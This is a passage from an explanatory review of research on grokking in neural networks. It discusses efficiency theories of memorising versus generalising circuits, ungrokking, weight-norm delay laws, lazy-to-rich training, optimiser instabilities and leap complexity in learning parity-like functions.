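They first tested the theory's prediction that the weight norm needed to produce logits of a given size rises with dataset size for memorising but stays constant for the rule. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule. To isolate the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95 per cent of the logits, by norm, came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. They varied the dataset size, weight decay and random starting weights, then compared runs whose logits for the right answer were about the same size. Larger datasets required larger weight norms in the memorising networks but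 made no difference in the generalising ones.

The results varied a good deal with the starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random labels may also make memorising look less efficient than it is, since they prevent the network from treating a + b and b + a as one question. The finding that memorising becomes less efficient with more data should still hold, because treating the two as one question at most halves the number of answers to store.

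The next two predictions concern ungrokking, in which a network loses a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. The rule still answers every pair in the subset correctly, but if the subset is smaller than D_crit, storing the subset's answers takes less weight than keeping the rule. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy on the other pairs will drop sharply once the subset is smaller than a certain size, and that the strength of weight decay won't affect that size.

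Both predictions held. One set of runs used subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten random seeds for each size. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to a poor level while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, and with intermediate subsets, test accuracy ended up in between. When the researchers varied weight decay, final accuracy at each subset size stayed almost the same. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, retraining for 100,000 steps, and test accuracy often fell to nearly zero. For most of these tasks, too, the subset size at which accuracy dropped didn't depend on weight decay.

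In ungrokking, additional training removes a rule the network has already learned. Longer training moves the network towards the more efficient circuit, which is the generalising one only if the training set is large enough. Efficiency can therefore explain ungrokking, but the difficulty of finding a rule cannot explain it alone, because these networks had already found the rule.

The prediction about weight decay fits less easily with an earlier result. For p = 53, Nanda and colleagues' network generalised only after they made weight decay five times as strong. If the strength of weight decay can't change which circuit is more efficient, the network should eventually have learned the rule at the original setting too, unless something else prevented it. Weight decay does strongly affect timing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs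 that grokked and found that the time until generalisation begins varies with weight decay to the power −0.64. By that formula, doubling the weight decay shortens the wait by about 36 per cent. The time varied more steeply with the share of the data used for training.

The remaining prediction is semi-grokking, delayed generalisation that stops at middling test accuracy. Near D_crit the two circuits are about equally efficient, so training might end with a mixture of both. Under the theory, one circuit could also take over completely, so failing to find semi-grokking wouldn't have refuted it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalised fully.

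One run, with 1,532 training pairs, reached 55 per cent test accuracy after about 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, then rose to 100 per cent as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also expect that many of the six semi-grokking runs would generalise fully with more training, so it is hard to tell a stable mixture from a slow transition.

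In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues' network was still memorising after 40,000 steps when it trained on 2,554 pairs, 20 per cent of the total. It may have needed more steps, since it had more pairs to train on than any of the 200 runs.

However, the experiments don't yield a single value for D_crit. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If only the efficiency of the two circuits mattered, both groups should have needed the same number of pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is too simple a concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which versions of the circuits form.

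Vaintrob and Rimsky's estimates of the learning coefficient give a similar figure. If they still held at p = 113, the rule would have the same learning coefficient as 904 stored answers, which is within the range where ungrokking left networks at about 70 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, since the estimates come from much smaller primes and don't measure weight norm.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, measures a related threshold, the share of possible examples that a network must see before it generalises. Such a threshold is easier to observe than a circuit's efficiency, but observing one isn't enough to show that efficiency causes it.

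### A few neurons take over

Weight norm is a single number for a whole network, so it doesn't show where in the network the change happens. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) tracked individual neurons in a network that learned a different task, sparse parity. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. The answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network had to discover. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay.

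At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that could alone reproduce the network's predictions. They removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on a large part of the hidden layer. When test accuracy jumped from chance to 100 per cent, the group shrank to six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

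These sizes fit known ways of computing the rule. Three values of +1 or −1 have eight combinations, and a network can use one neuron for each. Merrill and colleagues also give a construction with six neurons. A third needs only four, but no run produced it, so training didn't end with the smallest possible circuit. The researchers inferred the algorithm from the number of neurons and did not work out what each neuron computes.

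The neurons that later took over had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before the jump. Their weights then grew rapidly, while most of the other neurons shrank towards zero. This is the transfer that the efficiency account describes, here between two groups of neurons in one network. The role of weight decay is especially clear because the loss is zero for any example that the network gets right by a margin of at least 1. Unlike the loss in modular addition, it doesn't keep falling as the outputs grow. Once all the training examples had that margin, only weight decay could drive further change.

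Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth of a few neurons causes the jump in accuracy, but they didn't test this by intervening on those neurons. They saw the same pattern with weaker weight decay and with a product of four numbers.

They also hesitate to call the earlier, dense group of neurons a memoriser. In a separate experiment with transformers on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of unseen pairs that appeared in the training data in reverse order. On division, where order matters, accuracy was close to zero. So the addition network had learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add.

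### When more data slows learning

On the efficiency account, more training examples should favour the rule. However, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, tested whether more data always makes learning faster and found that on one task it doesn't.

The task uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm from biology, which compares two strings of DNA letters by filling in a table of scores. Each entry depends on three neighbouring entries and on whether two letters match. So and colleagues gave small transformers two strings of five letters and trained them to write out the whole table of 36 numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right. They varied the training set from 200 to 100,000 examples, out of about a million possible pairs of strings, and counted the training steps until 98 per cent of the answers to unseen examples were correct, with a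 limit of 50,000 steps per run.

With too few examples, the networks didn't reach the target within the limit. When they had enough examples to reach it, they learned fastest with an intermediate number and more slowly with the largest number tested. The best number of examples changed when the researchers varied the number of layers, the number of examples per step or the weight decay. In three-digit multiplication, however, more examples made learning faster up to a point, after which the time stayed roughly constant.

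The comparison depends on whether training time is counted in steps or in passes through the dataset. Each step used 160 examples, so 50,000 steps amount to 1,600 passes through a set of 5,000 examples but only 80 passes through a set of 100,000. Larger datasets needed fewer passes, as one would normally expect. The averages also leave out runs that never reached the target, so they show how fast the successful runs were, not how likely a run was to succeed.

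To compare learning the rule with memorising, So and colleagues added four random binary digits to the end of each answer. No rule predicts these digits, so the network could only memorise them. With small datasets, it learned the table and the random digits at about the same pace. With larger datasets, it learned the much longer table first, and memorising the four digits took more steps as the dataset grew.

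These results don't contradict the theory of Varma and colleagues, which is about the circuit a network has at the end of training. The theory doesn't predict that learning gets faster with every example beyond the critical size. The results with random digits support part of it, since memorising became slower as there was more to memorise. But the results also show that the order of learning can reverse. With enough data, the network was using the rule on many examples before it had finished memorising, so one of the three ingredients of grokking was missing. In the simulation by Varma's group, the delay disappeared when the rule was no longer slower to learn.

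To look for a cause of the slowdown, So and colleagues used a simpler task, predicting how a row of 20 cells changes over time. Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Across all possible rows, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. In a small sample, chance imbalances make single neighbours slightly informative, but these imbalances fade as the sample grows. When the researchers trained networks on rows with 13 to 15 cells on, which makes each neighbour informative, the networks learned the rule faster, even though the test rows had no such imbalance. When they removed the dependence on single neighbours from the first step of the training examples, the networks took longer to fit those examples. A larger dataset can therefore weaken accidental clues that help a network find a rule. Both changes also altered other properties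 of the inputs, so the experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the clues.

### What efficiency does not explain

The theory depends on weight decay, yet networks sometimes grok without it, as one trained on division by Power and colleagues did. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends weakly towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay, but they didn't test the idea.

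Researchers disagree about how important weight norm is. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which the norm rose as networks without weight decay generalised, which shows that grokking does not always require a falling norm. The experiments are weaker evidence against efficiency, which concerns the ratio of logits to norm, because both can grow freely without weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that when the norm was held at chosen values during training, the delay depended exponentially on it, and one formula fitted four sizes of the modular addition task. The norm can therefore control the delay in some settings, but it is not the only factor that does.

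Weight norm is also only one of the limits on a network. Varma and colleagues mention others, namely the capacity of narrow layers and interference between circuits. Their theory has no term for the number of parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) accounts for model size by comparing the time needed to memorise with the time needed to generalise.

The larger gap in the theory is its third ingredient, the assumption that the rule is slower to learn. In the simulation, it was slower because of a starting value the researchers chose. They list the cause as an open question, along with why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. Efficiency may account for some of that growth, because the rule's efficiency advantage, which drives the replacement, disappears as the dataset approaches its critical size. But weight can move to a generalising circuit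 only after training has begun to form one, and the finished circuit's efficiency does not strengthen the gradient towards its first parts.

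## Training time: what is learned early and what late

If training stops early, the network may have learned the rule or only memorised the training data, depending on how long it takes to start learning the rule. Researchers have proposed several causes for this delay, and experimenters can remove most of them without changing the task, the data or the size of the network.

### Weights that start too large

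In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trace the delay in grokking to the size of the weights at the start of training. They trained networks with the weight norm held at different fixed values and plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, high at small norms and flat near zero at large ones, because large weights can fit the data in many ways. The test loss curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a moderate norm, w_c.

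A network that starts well above w_c quickly finds a way to fit its training data. Hardly any gradient remains after that, so only weight decay, or something with a similar effect, keeps moving the weights. If weight decay has strength γ, the norm shrinks from its starting value w₀ as w₀e^(−γt) and reaches the good region after

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

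Liu and colleagues checked this with a small network that learned to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. The best weight norm was about the usual starting norm. When the weights started at half that size, the network generalised quickly, with or without weight decay. When they started at twice that size, it never generalised without weight decay. It generalised late with γ = 0.03 and much sooner with γ = 1, for which the formula gives waits of about 77,000 and 2,300 steps respectively at their learning rate of 0.0003. Weight decay did not change how long the network took to fit its training data.

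Large starting weights also delayed generalisation on more ordinary data. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting weights by as much as nine. On 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. With ordinary starting weights it generalised early, but that run also had no weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting size. A network that predicted a property of molecules generalised late from large starting weights without any weight decay, so something else in training must have favoured the solution that generalised.

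These set-ups are artificial, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't explain why networks grok modular arithmetic from ordinary starting weights. Their explanation is that the right size for the starting weights depends on how the network represents the numbers. If the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, the later layers have to tell apart roughly p different sums, whereas random positions give them roughly p² unrelated pairs, which require larger weights. Starting weights that suit the random positions are therefore too large for the evenly spaced ones.

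They tested this on the one-layer transformer for p = 113 by scaling its initial weights to 0.8 times their usual size and holding the weight norm at that level throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. The number of parameters, depth and task were unchanged, but stopping training early no longer left a network that had only memorised its training examples.

### Testing a formula for the delay

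Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the same idea into a general law. Up to a constant factor,

T_grok − T_mem = (1/γ_eff) × log(V_mem/V_post).

T_mem is the step at which training accuracy first passes 99 per cent, and T_grok is the step at which validation accuracy does. V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its data, V_post is the squared norm after it has generalised, and γ_eff is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. Truong and colleagues put this rate at no less than the learning rate times the weight decay.

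The derivation makes two strong assumptions: that the training gradient disappears once the network fits its data, so that only weight decay changes the weights, and that the network's output stays approximately linear in its weights throughout the transition. By the condition that Truong and colleagues derive, the second assumption would require a width far above 2,000, but their transformer has a width of 128. They reply that the norm shrinks along an almost perfect exponential curve. But a smoothly shrinking norm doesn't show that the network keeps its old features, and Nanda and colleagues observed a new circuit forming during this period on the same task.

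The law predicted the ranking of delays fairly well. Across 49 runs of modular addition with seven primes, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. All 40 runs with weight decay between 0.1 and 1 generalised, and they took longer when the decay was weaker.

It was much less successful at predicting how long a delay lasts. For p = 97, the average squared norms were 4,297 and 307, and the fitted rate was about 0.00145 per step, which gives a delay of roughly 1,800 steps. The measured delay was 950. Truong and colleagues list a prediction of 1,322 steps for this case, but that figure corresponds to a rate of 0.002, the rate at which weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm. A weight that loses a thousandth of its value loses about two thousandths of its square. They conclude that the optimiser made the norm shrink 41 per cent faster than weight decay alone, but the fitted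 rate is below 0.002, so the squared norm actually shrank more slowly.

Changing the task causes a larger error. For multiplication modulo 97, the average squared norms were 9,622 and 394, from which the law predicts a delay no more than about 20 per cent longer than for addition. The actual delay was three and a half times as long. A law that holds up to a constant factor can fit both tasks only if the constant differs between them, and then the norms alone don't determine the delay.

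The learning rate also poses a problem for the law. When Truong and colleagues cut the rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the law predicted an increase from 840 steps to about 17,000 if the norms stayed the same, but the networks took about 100,000.

The experiments provide little evidence about the limits of the law. With weight decay of 0.01, no network generalised, but these runs ended after 15,000 steps. Networks with ten times as much decay had needed about 12,700, so the law implies a wait of more than 100,000. With weight decay of 2, three of ten networks generalised after more than 40,000 steps, although the average norm was practically the same at memorisation and afterwards. The law predicts no delay in that case, so either these networks also memorised very late or something other than the time the norm takes to shrink delayed generalisation. Truong and colleagues also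 propose using the formula at the moment of memorisation to predict the delay. Over 60 runs at a single setting, its average error was 35 per cent, and it overestimated the delay in 57.

Other work also links stronger weight decay to a shorter wait before generalisation. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models, where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Kim found the same scaling on modular addition. In *Omnigrok*, the time to generalise on modular addition was also inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. However, the exponent fitted to 297 other runs was −0.64, well short of the −1 that inverse proportionality implies, so the exact relation depends on the set-up.

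Delayed generalisation can also occur when training favours kinds of simplicity other than a small norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, presented at a 2025 conference, reports grokking when training favours sparse networks, which use few connections, or low-rank ones, whose weight grids contain few independent patterns. A weaker penalty could lead to better generalisation but needed longer training. How many steps count as "long" therefore depends on which kind of simplicity training favours and how strongly.

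### Four outcomes of the same training

A shrinking norm doesn't by itself give a network a useful way to represent its inputs. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studied how such a representation forms in a small model trained to add two numbers. The model gives each number a trainable position, adds the two positions and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer.

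Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and 5 + 9 is not. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both questions and outputs 14 each time. Evenly spaced positions make this work for every pair. For the numbers from 0 to 9, the researchers calculated that the training data usually force the positions into even spacing only when they include more than about 40 per cent of the pairs. The positions take longest to settle just above that level. This is one possible explanation for the long delays near the smallest workable training set, and it doesn't involve weight norm.

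Liu and colleagues then varied the learning rates of the positions and the decoder, as well as the decoder's weight decay. They sorted the runs into four phases by when accuracy passed 90 per cent.

| Phase | Training data | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | learned | learned with little delay |
| Grokking | learned | learned much later |
| Memorisation | learned | not learned within the run |
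| Confusion | not learned | not learned |

When the decoder learned quickly and the positions changed slowly, the model memorised, because the decoder could fit the data before the positions became orderly. Learning worked best when the positions changed somewhat faster than the decoder. When the decoder learned very slowly, the model still generalised but took a long time to learn anything.

Grokking occurred in a range of settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and Liu and colleagues regard it as a result of badly chosen settings. They removed the delay in generalisation in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. With enough dropout, the network generalised in fewer than 1,000 steps. The boundary between grokking and memorisation is less definite than it appears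 in the table, because a network that had only memorised by the end of its run might have generalised in a longer one.

### Fixed features first, new features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by a change in the way the network learns. While the weights θ remain close to their starting values θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

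f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a list of features of x. The starting weights fix these features, and training only decides how much each one counts. The network's answer to a new question then depends on the training examples with similar starting features, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. In modular addition, the symbols start out with arbitrary representations, so there is little reason to expect the features of (100, 30) to resemble those of other pairs whose answer is 17. The network can therefore fit its training pairs with these features and still fail on new ones. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

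On this account, a delay needs three conditions:

- The starting features suit the task poorly.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss falls along with training loss.
- The network begins in the lazy regime.

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network to fit a polynomial by plain gradient descent. It grokked without weight decay or any other regularisation, which counts against any theory that grokking requires weight decay. They also found evidence for their account with MNIST, one-layer transformers and networks trained to imitate other networks.

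Interventions that take a network out of the lazy regime support the account. *Position* (2025), a paper that uses simple linear models to explain training, lists several: enlarging the target values, shrinking the inputs, starting with smaller weights or scaling down the network's output. Kumar and colleagues had found that such changes removed the delay in various settings. *Omnigrok* also predicts that smaller starting weights remove the delay, so that result doesn't favour either explanation. Enlarging the targets is more informative because it leaves the starting weights unchanged.

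*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu et al., 2024) proves that a sharp late change can occur in networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If such a network starts with large weights and is trained with weak weight decay, gradient descent first settles on a solution that uses the starting features. It stays there for a long time, then moves quickly towards a solution with the smallest norm or the largest margin, meaning the clearest separation between right and wrong answers for weights of a given size.

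Early and late training thus favour different solutions to the same data, but this produces grokking only if the early solution generalises badly and the late one well. Lyu and colleagues note that large starting weights and weak weight decay may not be the only cause. Training can also drift towards larger margins, or towards regions where small changes to the weights matter less, though the change may then be less sudden. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the late phase as a slow movement through the many weight settings that fit the training data, started or accelerated by weight decay.

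The switch from lazy to rich training can begin before the jump in test accuracy. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that the neural tangent kernel moved away from its starting state well before test performance improved. The jump coincided more closely with a change in how easily a linear readout could separate the network's internal responses to different classes. This is evidence that feature learning begins before the jump. A version of Kumar's account in which feature learning takes time to improve test accuracy is still possible, since Nanda and colleagues also found that the Fourier circuit formed long before it improved test accuracy.

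### A delay with no rule to discover

A simple model by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, shows how training can fit noise first even when the rule is available from the start. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so its sign always gives the right answer, but ε may be very small. The other d inputs are random noise. The model's output is

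f(x) = u × v × εy + w · z,

where z is the noise and u, v and the weights w are trainable. A small training set always contains some chance correlations between noise and labels, and the model can use them to fit its data.

The useful quantity is θ = εuv, the contribution of the core feature to the right answer. On new data the noise is uninformative, so test accuracy depends only on the ratio of θ to the norm of w. When ε and the weight decay λ are small, the noise weights adjust quickly and the core contribution then grows approximately as

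dθ/dt = 2εq(1 − θ)θ − 2λθ.

Here q is the share of the variation in the training labels that the noise cannot account for. Growth is slow because ε is small and because the growth rate is proportional to θ, which starts small. The time to learn the core feature is roughly proportional to 1/(εq). Weight decay doesn't appear in that expression because the delay can occur without it.

Too much weight decay stops the model from learning the core feature. Its contribution θ ends at 1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if that is negative. In one experiment, with 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the noise could account for about nine tenths of the variation, so q was about 0.1. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the formula gives a final contribution of zero, and the model never reached the target of 95 per cent test accuracy. With ε = 0.1 and the same λ, the formula gives 0.9, and the model reached the target late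 in training.

The outcome also depends on the amount of data. With more noise inputs than examples, the model can fit every label using the noise alone, and q is zero when there is no weight decay. No training error then remains to drive learning of the core feature, so training longer doesn't help. If there are fewer noise inputs than examples, some error remains and slowly builds up the core contribution. When the number of noise inputs is only slightly below the number of examples, the noise weights also settle slowly, so test accuracy stays low for a while even after the model has learned the core feature.

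This model is very small, responds linearly to its inputs and doesn't have to discover the rule. But it separates two reasons a rule can take long to learn, which modular addition mixes together. The rule may have many parts, or its signal may be faint compared with the accidental patterns in the training data.

### The optimiser and the limits of arithmetic

The explanations so far mostly leave out the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Many grokking experiments use Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found in *The Slingshot Mechanism* that such optimisers can become unstable very late in training. Stable and unstable periods alternate, and the norm of the last layer's weights follows the same cycle. They call each cycle a slingshot. In their experiments, networks trained without explicit regularisation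 grokked almost only at the onset of a slingshot.

On this account, training has to last until an instability moves the network away from the solution it has memorised. But the evidence is only that slingshots and late generalisation coincide under certain settings, and Kumar and colleagues trained a network that grokked with plain gradient descent, without an adaptive optimiser. Slingshots may therefore be one route to late generalisation, but they are not required for it.

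Computer arithmetic can also prevent late generalisation. In exact arithmetic, some gradient always remains after a network has fitted its training data, but on a computer it can disappear because the machine stores only a limited number of digits. When the right answer's logit is far above the others, adding their tiny contributions to the total leaves the stored number unchanged. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the lead reaches about 17. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and the example contributes nothing to training.

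*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse, after the formula that turns logits into probabilities, and finds that it prevented grokking in networks trained without regularisation. With a modified form of gradient descent, networks generalised quickly without overfitting first. Some networks that seem to need weight decay may therefore be failing because of rounding errors. More training steps cannot help a network that has lost its gradients in this way.

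The most direct challenge to the usual order comes from modular addition networks trained by Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky. Most of these networks learned a good part of the rule, and so improved suddenly on unseen pairs, while their training accuracy was still below 50 per cent.

In his conversation with Kaarel, Dmitry Vaintrob reports that the optimiser and learning rate affected whether networks learned the rule or memorised answers, as well as how fast they learned. Networks trained with Adam learned the rule more often than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on a sample of the data. With large learning rates, sometimes 0.1 or more, networks could learn the rule almost at once. When he and Rimsky lowered the learning rate and trained for longer to compensate, the networks were more likely to keep memorised answers. His preferred explanation is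 that large, noisy steps disturb stored answers more than they disturb a rule that helps on every example. Explicit regularisation was almost never necessary, and some designs with frozen layers did better without it.

These are informal recollections, and most of the comparisons lack run counts or curves. Vaintrob is unsure whether the slow runs were truly stuck or would have found the rule after an enormous number of steps. Still, the reports suggest that training time should not be treated as a single quantity, because two runs with the same product of steps and learning rate can end with different solutions.

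Late generalisation doesn't require a neural network. Miller and colleagues found it in Gaussian processes, which make predictions for new inputs from their similarity to known ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists further cases, including linear estimators and ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Such models can improve late while their features stay fixed. A late rise in test accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has formed a new circuit. In modular addition, the evidence for a new circuit comes from the experiments that examined the network's internal workings.

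### When longer training makes things worse

Wrong labels can reverse the order in which a network learns. Suppose one training label in ten is wrong. The correct labels all fit the rule and push the network in a similar direction, but the wrong ones follow no pattern, so the network has to store them separately. It may learn much of the rule first and memorise the errors later. Memorising them disturbs its answers to similar inputs.

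In *Deep Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with some deliberately wrong labels. In large networks, test error fell, rose while the network was fitting the wrong labels, then fell again with further training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In networks of intermediate size, test error fell and then rose without falling again, so stopping early gave the best result. Liu and colleagues point out that the second fall resembles grokking, since in both cases generalisation improves after a period of overfitting. Unlike grokking, double descent also has an early fall in test error. This matters to an experimenter with limited training time, because a network stopped early can learn most of the rule while memorising few of the wrong labels.

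Longer training can also do harm when the labels are correct. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, this happens when there are more noise inputs than examples, the core signal is faint and weight decay is used. Once the noise weights have fitted the labels, weight decay shrinks whatever the model has learned of the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance. Something similar happened to the transformers that lost the rule when Varma and colleagues retrained them on small subsets.

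Stopping training early produces a network that has memorised rather than generalised only under fairly specific conditions. The network has to see the same examples repeatedly. Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, calculate the gap between training and test loss for a simple network and find that grokking arises only when training reuses one dataset. There must be enough examples for the network to learn the rule eventually, but few enough for it to memorise them first. Most labels must be correct, because otherwise the examples that take longest to fit are the mislabelled ones, which the network can only memorise. Something must also slow the learning of the rule early on, such as weights that start too large, starting features that suit the task badly or a faint useful signal.

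*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) treats grokking as the worst case of generalisation, in which a network needs extra training time after it has fitted its data. In easier cases, the network generalises before or while it fits the data, so it can learn the rule in a short run. When memorisation comes first, more steps help only if something still moves the network towards the rule. Weight decay, a remaining training error or an unstable optimiser can do this. If the network can fit every label from noise alone, or if rounding has removed the gradient and nothing else is acting on the weights, a longer run ends with the same memorised answers.

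## Leap complexity: how long a rule takes to find

Most causes of delay discussed so far, such as starting weights that are too large, lie in the network or its training. But some rules take longer to find than others even when the network and its training are the same. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, try to predict the learning time from the rule's formula.

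The inputs are lists of d random numbers, each +1 or −1. The answer depends on only a few of these numbers, and the network has to learn which ones. It trains by online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD), which uses a new random example at every step.

### Counting new inputs

Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs in exactly one way. If +1 stands for true, the function that is true when x1 and x2 are both true is (x1 + x2 + x1x2 − 1)/2, and the one that is true when they agree is the single product x1x2.

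When a function's products are listed in some order, each product adds zero or more inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest number of inputs added by any one product, using the order that makes this largest number as small as possible. In the first function above, x1 and x2 each add one new input and x1x2 then adds none, so the leap is 1. In the second, the only product adds two inputs at once, so the leap is 2.

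The functions x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and x1 + x2x3 + x4x5x6 are both sums of three products, with degrees 1, 2 and 3. In the first, each product adds one new input, so the leap is 1. In the second, the products share no inputs, so x4x5x6 adds three new inputs whatever the order of the products, and the leap is 3.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of steps grows as d to the power max(leap − 1, 1). Each step involves a calculation for about d weights per neuron, so the total computing time grows as d to the power max(leap, 2). The table shows what this means for d = 100, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

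| Function | New inputs per product | Leap | Steps | Operations per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| x1 + x2x3 + x4x5x6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3, 3 | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |

The last two rows show that a longer formula can be much faster to learn. Adding x1x2x3 to the product of six inputs cuts the predicted number of steps by a factor of a million, because the network can find three of the inputs first and then use them to find the other three. The number of bits needed to write a rule down is therefore a poor predictor of how long a network takes to find it.

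### How one product leads to the next

Gradient descent can increase the weight on an input only if doing so immediately lowers the error. For the target x1x2, x1 alone gives no information about the answer, because x2 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Misiakiewicz (2023), in *Learning latent low-dimensional functions with neural networks*, analyses this case for a neuron with weights u1 and u2 on the two relevant inputs. When d is very large, both weights start at practically zero. At first, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both barely grow.

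With the target x1 + x1x2, u1 grows at a rate proportional to 1 + u2, so it grows even when both weights are zero. The weight u2 grows at a rate proportional to u1 × (1 + u2), so it starts to grow once u1 is above zero.

In a network with a finite number of inputs, the random starting weights provide a weak signal. For a product of k inputs, Abbe and colleagues put the initial signal at about d^(−(k−1)/2) for each relevant input and d^(−(k+1)/2) for each irrelevant one. With d = 100 and k = 3, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. The gradient noise from a single example is about 1, and averaging over n examples reduces it to about 1/√n. A signal of 0.01 should therefore stand out after roughly 10,000 examples, which matches the conjectured number of steps.

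In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) had earlier proved a more complete result for leap 1, for very wide two-layer networks trained in small steps. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input, which means its leap is at most 1. They proved that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn nearly all functions with this property and no functions without it.

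One exception is x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2x3. The three inputs are interchangeable, so a neuron's weights on them grow at the same rate, and the network fails to learn the function in that time. Changing the coefficients of x2 and x3 to 0.99 and 1.01 removes this symmetry. Such exceptions are a vanishingly small share of leap-1 functions.

A low leap helps only if the network can change its features. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn a function of degree 3, whatever the function's leap. For d = 100, that is about a million for both x1x2x3 and x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. A network in the lazy regime therefore cannot use the lower-degree terms to find the higher-degree ones.

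### What Abbe and colleagues proved

The general conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights favour no direction, and it assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows. The proof covers a narrower case:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead of being +1 or −1.
- The network has two layers and smooth neurons.
- Training adjusts the first layer completely before it starts on the second, and a correction after each step keeps the first layer's weights within bounds.
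- Each product in the target contains all the inputs of the previous one and adds at least two more, as in x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6.

Under these conditions, Abbe and colleagues proved that about d^(leap − 1) steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For a single product, they also proved that stopping the first layer's training somewhat earlier leaves a narrow network unable to fit the function, however long the second layer is trained. A network trained too briefly has learned almost nothing, and it has not memorised anything either, because no example was repeated.

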